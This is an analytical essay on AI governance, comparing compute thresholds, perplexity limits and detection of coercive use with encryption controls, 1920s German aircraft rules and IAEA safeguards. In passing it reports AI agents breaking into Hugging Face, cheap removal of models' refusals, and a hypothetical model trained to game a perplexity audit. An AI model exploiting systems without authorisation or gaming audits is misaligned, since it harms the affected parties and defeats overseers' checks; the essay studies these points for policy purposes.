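*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) disputes the assumption that danger rises with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Ukraine's army uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest LLMs. They run on small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. Someone in China has assembled a set of images for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Neither Ukraine's models nor a model trained on those images needs a large computing cluster.

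Gupta and Reddie think counting compute also makes policy unstable. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, not evidence about misuse. Officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so the limits became negotiable. The owners of the largest infrastructure have the most influence in those negotiations and can define "security" as whatever protects their lead.

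Gupta and Reddie instead define weaponisation by its effects. An AI system counts as weaponised through "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially facilitate such effects. The intent test covers a terrorist who misuses an ordinary system. Because intent is hard to prove, the capability test covers a system that can already design a new pathogen or exploit an unknown software flaw, whatever its developer wanted. In effect, Gupta and Reddie draw the line at a very short conversion time. A model that would become dangerous after a trivial change counts as weaponised, but a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not.

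The definition would be applied through tests that specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware. In a cyber test, a model would attack deliberately flawed software in an isolated environment while examiners recorded how often it succeeded and how long it took. A military test might measure how well a model recognised targets when its sensors were damaged. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would design the tests, and a secure public computing facility would run them.

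This proposal still puts some controls on compute. A chip maker would have to lend new hardware for testing before it could get an export licence. If a cluster of mid-range chips passed a test for dangerous capabilities, the Commerce Department would have to revise its limits to match. Gupta and Reddie object to defining danger by compute, but accept compute as a tool of enforcement.

The definition would also count a general model as weaponised if it could exploit unknown flaws, even while it was reviewing a customer's code. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face suggest that leading models can already exploit such flaws. Regulators would then have to either restrict those models for everyone or decide who could use them and for what, which would amount to licensing.

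A test of what a model can do also doesn't measure how many copies an operator runs or which accounts those copies can reach. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that tests before release predict risk poorly, partly because risk also depends on how widely a model is used and on the condition of the society around it. It proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is.

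### Stronger targets and better institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take up that idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to test drugs faster instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent. They want a wide range of defences against AI's dangers and call resilience the most neglected of them.

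Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, define resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They say resilience would involve hospitals, schools and power companies using AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before criminals did. Security researchers would earn rewards for reporting flaws in public services as well as in technology companies' products. Firms that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

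Supporters of this approach have a precedent in software testing. Programs called fuzzers, which feed other software unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, and governments did not ban them. They became important defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restrictions on AI companies fall on toolmakers rather than on the people who do the harm. They also think that one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat such restrictions. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that insisted on keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would have to control more and more of what people publish and run.

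Their case depends on governments and companies doing this work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has underinvested in resilience and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The targets may therefore be getting weaker. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, but hospitals would still need to have their old software replaced.

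When prevention fails, the victim needs to contain the damage. A hospital under attack has to disconnect infected machines, use paper records to keep treating patients, and restore its data from copies the attacker could not reach. It also has to warn others, because someone running a million agents could try to exploit the same flaw at thousands of hospitals at once. In 2022 Congress told the federal cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which could be much too slow for attacks by agents.

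Relying on slow organisations has a deeper problem. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but a government that wants to coerce its own people normally depends on organisations. If AI agents replace staff who might have refused to take part, the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues expect to slow AI's effects disappears where it protects people most.

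### What happened to encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government tool. Officials at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then feared that wider use of encryption would leave them unable to read what they collected. For about two decades, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

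For much of the 1990s, companies could readily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit was meant to let foreigners buy encryption that the NSA could break. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours for a 56-bit key and around 10¹⁹ years for a 128-bit key.

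The controls were hard to enforce because software is easy to copy. After the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters printed the program's source code in a book, a format the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into working software. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that foreign rivals could sell it freely. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

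The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department, according to Patel, the judge in Daniel Bernstein's free-speech case. Officials eased the rules for banks and for products with "key recovery", which lets the authorities obtain a spare key. In 1998 they relaxed controls on products with 56-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

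Pressure also came from Congress and the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes lobbying by industry and privacy groups, and a bill to relax encryption controls that went through five committees. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein and struck down the controls on source code. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) expressed doubt that the ruling would last, and the court withdrew it in September to rehear the case. That month the administration announced that it would relax the controls. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

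Vermeer judges that the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption but did not stop determined users, who may have worried the NSA most. He also finds some evidence that the controls hurt the market leaders, as American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors. Chip controls can instead help leading American companies, as with the exemption for American cloud companies in the rule of November 2026.

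The export controls on encryption also weakened security. The trade group CCIA (2000) said so when the controls ended. Its members had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but later discoveries supported it. In March 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys designed for export. An attacker who intercepted a connection could make both sides use such a key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing.

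Since 2000, police have mostly pursued criminals who use encryption instead of trying to keep encryption from everyone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and read its users' messages. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. The operation is the best evidence for policing harmful use, but it worked because the police could eventually identify and arrest the users.

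### Closer to encryption or to uranium?

Vermeer compares four technologies on the features that affected how governments could control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive to compete in developing it | Yes | Decreasingly | No | No |
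| Physical assets that a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these answers describe a technology's early years. Few people saw the internet as a danger when it began, and the column on genetic engineering describes the field in 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules.

Judged by the same features, a large cluster resembles nuclear technology. It is expensive, has civilian and military uses, and consists of physical equipment that a state can find and count. A published AI model, which anyone can copy, resembles encryption. The critics' case is therefore stronger against controls on models than against controls on the largest sites.

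Vermeer considers different models for AI, depending on its risk and cost. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that states can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear system may suit it. If it poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If it is cheap but dangerous, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and looks to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves. But that agreement depended on a fairly small community with a shared view of the risks. Even many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it.

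Clusters also differ in an important way from encryption, which mainly protects people from others who want to read their messages. An encrypted message does nothing to anyone else, but a cluster can help a state read messages and act on them. Leaving clusters uncontrolled could therefore make surveillance easier, whereas freeing encryption made it harder. The analogy is closer for tools that find software flaws, which help defenders as well as attackers.

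### When punishment comes too late

Criminal law already covers much of what an attacker could do with agents. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who deliberately damage computers without authorisation, and allows a life sentence if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death. It also covers attempts, so police do not always have to wait for damage. Congress has taken a similar approach to dangerous information. A 1995 bill originally would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

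Civil courts can also act before harm occurs. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to freeze development of the most advanced AI, citing the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). American courts normally grant an emergency order only if serious harm is likely, not merely possible, which is hard to show for something that has never happened. If the groups won, a judge would be limiting AI capacity without a licensing agency's rules or technical staff.

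More often, liability comes only after the harm. The Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies received a three-year prison sentence, but the children had already been born with the changes. Damages can compensate a port owner for a week's lost business, but they cannot reverse a death or a coup.

Punishment deters people only if they expect someone to be able to impose it. A person planning to seize power expects to be punished only if the attempt fails, because success would give them control of the police and courts. Conspiracy law helps the authorities intervene before an attempt, because plotters have to recruit others who may talk. But an agreement with software would probably not count as a conspiracy, which requires at least two people.

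AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a "lasting first-mover advantage", but calls this unproven. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and plan to test for it, but report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The dispute matters less for a coup, because a leader who already commanded the police might need only many competent AI agents.

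How well the approach works depends mainly on who is using the agents:

| Coercive use | What the law can do | How well the approach fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion by a criminal gang | Arrest members within reach | Well, if targets are also hard to damage |
| A company losing control of its agents | Award damages and order changes | Well, if the harm is reversible and the company can pay |
| An attack by a foreign state | Charge officers who stay at home | Badly; defences do most of the work |
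| Small models that guide enemy drones | Very little in wartime | Badly, but controls on large clusters fail too |
| Surveillance by a government at home | Hear lawsuits, if victims can bring them | Only if courts and legislators are independent |
| Seizing lasting power | Punish a failed attempt | Not at all after success |

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over cyberattacks that included cutting off electricity in Ukraine. Russia's constitution bars it from extraditing its citizens. The charges therefore mainly limit where the officers can travel, and better-protected power stations would help Ukraine more than another indictment would.

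A government that uses AI agents against its own people is harder still to hold responsible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. Victims may not even get a court hearing. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A person secretly put on a list of protesters by an AI agent would have the same difficulty.

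## Can a numerical limit separate civilian from military capacity?

Courts can punish an attack without deciding how much computing power is too much. Most other controls need a number, such as the tonnages in the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Missile Technology Control Regime's 500 kg payload and 300 km range. Officials use these numbers to decide which plants to inspect and which sales to refuse. After the First World War, the Allies went further and used numerical limits to decide which German aircraft were civilian.

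### The German aircraft rules of 1922

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to keep a military or naval air force. It did not end civil flying, but the Allies banned Germany from building new aircraft until they had defined "civil". They issued their definitions on 14 April 1922 and lifted the ban three weeks later, according to a history of German aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981).

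*German Air Traffic* (1922), a report in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, gives the rules for German aircraft as the French under-secretary for air, Laurent Eynac, described them. An aeroplane counted as military, and was therefore illegal in Germany, if it could fly without a pilot, take military fittings, climb to 4,000 metres, reach 170 km per hour or carry more than 600 kg. The rules also limited fuel, and they limited the volume of airships to 30,000 cubic metres for rigid ones, 25,000 for semi-rigid and 20,000 for non-rigid.

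Most of these limits restricted something a bomber needs. Fuel gives it range, cargo space can hold bombs, and altitude and speed help the crew survive. Germany also had to declare its aircraft factories, register every aircraft, pilot and trainee, and keep no more spare engines and parts than its civil aircraft needed.

An Allied body called the Committee of Guarantee enforced the rules. Manufacturers had to send it a description of each new aircraft before building it, and its inspectors visited their factories. Some firms submitted designs they might never build, to keep the option of building them. Vocke is surprised that the Allies made so little use of what the inspectors learned.

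The Allies also applied the limits to existing aircraft. In November 1922 they had the Staaken E 4/20, a four-engined airliner for 12 to 18 passengers, scrapped. They had some reason to worry about it, because it could exceed 200 km per hour, close to the speed of the best fighters of 1920. But they also condemned six wartime aircraft that a government office used for aerial surveys, though these were long obsolete for combat.

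German manufacturers objected that the limits made flying more dangerous. The director of their association told the *Daily Telegraph* that an aircraft needs spare power for bad weather. An international air traffic association had advised that two-thirds of an engine's power should be enough for cross-country flight, with the rest in reserve. The director also argued against the limits on the grounds that there was not yet a sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft (*German Aircraft*, 1922). The Allies wanted the limits for the same reason.

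The limits applied only in Germany, so companies built elsewhere. The German government had already been paying firms to open factories abroad. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Rohrbach to Denmark. Eynac admitted that this was a "delicate point". Firms had also often evaded the building ban within Germany. Allied inspectors found forged serial numbers and engines hidden behind false walls, and in February 1922 they listed 190 aircraft that German firms had built or were building illegally.

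### The agreement of 1926

The limits lasted four years. On 22 May 1926 Germany signed an agreement with Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and Japan that replaced the limits, and the Allies withdrew the Committee of Guarantee. The agreement, published in the League of Nations' *Treaty Series*, sets no maximum speed, height or load. It bans armoured aircraft and any aircraft equipped to carry guns or bombs, or the sights and release gear for them. Pilotless aircraft remained illegal.

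Germany could build or import an aircraft that resembled a "modern" fighter only under a special licence, and only for international races or record attempts. The agreement lists the features to compare, including climbing speed, air speed and maximum altitude, but gives no figures. The standard therefore rose as fighters improved, whereas a limit of 170 km per hour would have stayed the same until somebody renegotiated it.

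The agreement also restricted subsidies and pilot training. The government could not subsidise airlines beyond "normal development" or subsidise amateur flying at all. Soldiers and sailors could not train as pilots, except for up to 36 who could learn privately at their own expense, with no more than six new permits a year. Another 36 who already held licences could keep flying. Fifty police officers could qualify as pilots to supervise commercial aviation, but the police could not own aircraft. Germany kept registers of factories, engines, aircraft and pilots for the League of Nations.

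The limits on people made sense because training a bomber crew takes far longer than fitting a bomb rack. But neither set of rules stopped Germany from building an air force. Its army had opened a secret flying school at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, in 1925, and in 1935 the government stopped pretending to comply and announced that it had one.

### Why airliners made poor bombers

P. R. C. Groves, a British officer who had helped monitor Germany's air disarmament, made the best-known case for treating airliners as potential weapons. In *The Times* in March 1922, he argued that an aeroplane could carry the same weight in bombs as in passengers, at the same speed and over the same distance. He wrote that any efficient passenger aircraft "can be transformed into an efficient bomber".

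The 600 kg limit was about the weight of seven passengers with light luggage, or of a dozen 50 kg bombs. Mechanics could fit external racks and a bombsight in days or even hours. According to Airminded (2006), a historian's account of the scare, people in Britain were alarmed because they believed that nothing could stop bombers and that an enemy could add hundreds of them to its air force almost overnight. Germany also had a thriving civil fleet, and in 1928 its airliners flew more than three times the distance that British ones did. The fear was strong enough that governments discussed international control of aviation in 1932.

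Groves's claim was reasonable in 1922 but wrong by the late 1930s. Airlines had to make a profit, so they wanted aircraft that were cheap to run. Air forces wanted bombers that could reach a target and escape fighters, and would pay for the fuel. The Douglas DC-3, an airliner introduced in the mid-1930s, cruised at around 300 km per hour, while a Spitfire fighter could exceed 550. According to Airminded, airliners would have been easy targets. Germany did use Junkers Ju 52 transports as bombers in Spain and Poland, but did not take them from airlines.

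The 1922 limits would have become just as outdated. By the late 1930s, a limit of 170 km per hour would have classed every competitive airliner as military without helping to identify which aircraft could survive over a defended city. Yet opinion changed slowly, and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart was still discussing converted airliners in 1939.

The divergence also affected only one task. Airliners still carried troops and cargo well, and the DC-3 became one of the most widely used military transports of the Second World War.

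### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have so far based most AI thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table lists the main thresholds and how long the illustrative 100,000-chip cluster and Colossus 2, the largest real site, would each take to reach them under the earlier assumptions.

| Law | Line | Illustrative cluster | Colossus 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
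| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | 2.9 days | 2.4 hours | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations in training | 29 days | About a day | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Same order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ operations in training | 42 minutes | Under 90 seconds | Revoked |
| Same order, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | Exactly on the line | About 29 times the line | Revoked |
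| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations in training | 29 days | About a day | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations in training | 29 days | About a day | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

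The American order of 2023 required companies to report large training runs, along with their security measures and test results. It also required anyone with a computing cluster in one data centre to report its location and size if the cluster was linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. This hardware threshold was the closest equivalent to the 1922 rules, because it measured what a machine could do instead of what its owner had done with it. But the order did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the threshold could have meant roughly 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

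California's law counts later modifications to a model as well as the original training. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with heavier duties for those above the revenue limit mentioned earlier. A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's.

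None of these thresholds separates civilian from military use, and lawmakers did not intend them to. The EU's Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry could run such a system far above the threshold without any duty under the Act. In 1922, by contrast, an aircraft above a limit was classed as military.

The best argument for counting FLOP is that a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. The danger of the finished model is much harder to predict. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone, since very few companies can afford 10²⁶ FLOP. The number helps officials decide which models to examine more closely, but it is less useful when a model can gain capability without more training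 compute.

### Better algorithms and smaller copies

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months, falling below the threshold in the American state laws. Chips are also getting cheaper, so more ordinary models exceed a limit that lawmakers meant for only the few most advanced. A fixed limit can therefore become too loose for dangerous models and too strict for harmless ones at the same time. Lowering it would solve the first problem but make the second worse.

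Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more direct way for a developer to stay below the threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced with the help of its R1 model, to train several smaller models that other companies had published. One of them had 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba had originally trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the original run took about 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's extra training added very little to that. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 63.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini, and used about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

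Lawmakers have tried to make numerical limits cover models trained on a stronger model's outputs. The EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer spends on generating artificial training data, but apparently not what another company spent on training the stronger model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a large one if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's smaller models probably cost far less than that, so the bill would probably have missed them.

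### Compute that no threshold counts

A developer can also improve results after training by using more compute each time the model runs. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and an operator can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Only part of that difference comes from the compute used to run the models, because reasoning models also go through more reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers.

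An agent fleet's strength depends even more on inference. The illustrative cluster performs about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second when it runs a million agents, so it would use about 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days. None of this compute would count towards the training thresholds above.

Adding an inference limit would not help much, because total inference mostly measures how widely a service is used. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve customers. That half equals about 17 of the illustrative clusters, at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each, and would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. A fleet of a thousand agents, which might be enough to attack a hospital, would need more than 300 years to reach that total. The limit would therefore apply to a service with a billion users long before it applied to the attackers.

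A limit on chips in one place, like the one in the revoked order, covers both training and inference. It is the most relevant of these limits to coercion because it would identify the sites where someone could run a very large fleet of agents. But every large commercial site would exceed it, whatever its agents were doing.

### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring what training produces rather than what it consumes. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended a score called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The model reads a passage it has not seen and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

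log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more of them when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

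OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

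Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity does reflect algorithmic improvements that produce a better predictor from the same compute. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to compute for this reason. OpenAI's own scores suggest that the difference matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best model's score, but at the new rate they would take about four months, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

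On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) summarises the reply as saying that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite its own risks, and that they could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. Lorica also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same prediction score, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3, although their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of that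 gain came from reinforcement learning.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would largely fix this if both companies used the same text.

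Deliberate cheating would be harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a company that trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. They still support the proposal, because delay has value and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

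This proposal would slow the arrival of models that people might not be able to control, but it is not designed to prevent coercion by an owner. It would not restrict how many copies of an existing model a company or government could run, or what those copies did.

### Will civilian and coercive compute diverge?

If AI followed the path of aircraft, a commercial cluster would become steadily worse at coercion and the need for a line would fade. Aircraft diverged because economy and speed required different designs, and because fighters shot down anything slow. The same pressures exist for only some coercive uses of compute:

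| Use | What civilian customers want | What a coercive user wants | Likely to diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding drones | Cheap, reliable navigation | Small chips and models that work despite jamming and damage | Yes, and partly has already |
| Reading messages | Low cost per page | Low cost per page | No |
| Finding flaws in software | The most capable model available | The most capable model available | No |
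| Replacing office staff | Agents that follow instructions | Agents that follow instructions, including illegal ones | Only if training against misuse holds |

Drones are the closest parallel to the history of the bomber. Ukraine's small models, mentioned earlier, do not need a large cluster, so a commercial data centre could not easily replace them in flight, though it may help to train them.

Surveillance creates no similar reason for designs to diverge, because businesses and police ministries both want to process large amounts of text cheaply. When cloud companies compete to lower that cost, the ministries benefit too.

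In cyber operations, pressure from an opponent may keep civilian and coercive systems alike, because defenders need models that find the same flaws that attackers look for. Good defences could make weak models useless for attack, just as fighters made slow airliners useless as bombers. But banks and hospitals will pay for the abilities that attackers want, because they need them for defence.

Developers could deliberately separate civilian from military AI capacity by training civilian models to refuse harmful work. These refusals would be a weaker barrier than an airliner's low speed. An air force could not have made an airliner as fast as a fighter without redesigning it, whereas someone with a copy of a model can often train away its refusals cheaply.

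Military and civilian AI do not appear to have diverged, and the best evidence so far is what armed forces buy. In its dispute with Anthropic, the American military wanted the company to lift restrictions on Claude, not to build a different kind of model. It would be a sign of divergence if governments began to order chips and models that no business would buy, and stopped competing for the commercial ones. Separate buildings and secure networks would be weaker evidence, because the equipment inside could still be the same as what businesses use.

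Examiners could directly test how easily a commercial model converts to military use. They could give it and a specialised military model the same task, such as breaking into a copy of a power company's network, and measure how much extra training the commercial model needed to match the military one. If it needed 1 per cent of its original training compute, conversion would be quick and the two models would be close to interchangeable. If it needed half, they would have diverged for that task. Examiners would have to repeat the test for each use and each generation of models, since airliners went from being plausible bombers to being too easy to shoot down in about 15 years, yet remained useful for carrying troops.

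## Would a turn to coercive use be noticed in time?

Even if no numerical limit can separate civilian from military capacity, a state could allow the capacity and watch for signs that someone is converting it to military use. This works only if inspectors notice the conversion early enough for someone to stop it. Nuclear inspectors have expressed that requirement in kilograms and days, so their system is a good starting point for asking whether anyone could do the same for compute.

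### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert material to weapons. Its rules for these checks, known as safeguards, start from a "significant quantity". The safeguards glossary of the IAEA defines this as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a bomb:

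| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

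According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time it would take to convert the material for use in a weapon. They can take longer in a country where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this conversion time and the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed for a bomb, together determine how often inspectors must visit. The IAEA sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. The significant quantity is therefore partly a judgement about how much inspection governments will fund.

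Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records whether anyone has moved it. Some of these devices send their data to the IAEA, so staff can notice a problem before the next visit. During a visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, much as chemical inspectors do. They have to measure the material as well as count the containers, because a state could replace missing material with dummy fuel or with material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors left.

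### A worked example

Suppose a store holds uranium enriched to 60 per cent, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Inspectors find the following:

| Uranium | kg |
|---|---|
| Stock at the last inspection | 400 |
| Received since | 50 |
| Shipped since | 30 |
| **Should be in the store** | **420** |
| Measured in the store | 378 |
| **Missing** | **42** |

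The missing uranium contains 25.2 kg of uranium-235 (42 kg × 0.6), just over one significant quantity. As a pure compound, it would take one to three weeks to convert.

Inspectors should normally check such material every month. If someone removed it the day after an inspection, the inspectors would discover the loss about 29 days later. Even if conversion took three weeks, it could have finished eight days before that. If a broken seal raised the alarm after two days, and inspectors needed three more days to reach the site and confirm the loss, other governments would have 16 days to respond to a three-week conversion but only two days to respond to a one-week conversion. Monthly visits alone are too slow for this material, so timely detection depends heavily on the seals and cameras.

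### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can account for all the material a state has declared without learning whether it has hidden more. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear complex about twice a year, counted the reactor fuel and found all of it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some in the same complex. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the fuel that inspectors were counting. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found nothing missing. The war stopped the programme before Iraq could finish a weapon.

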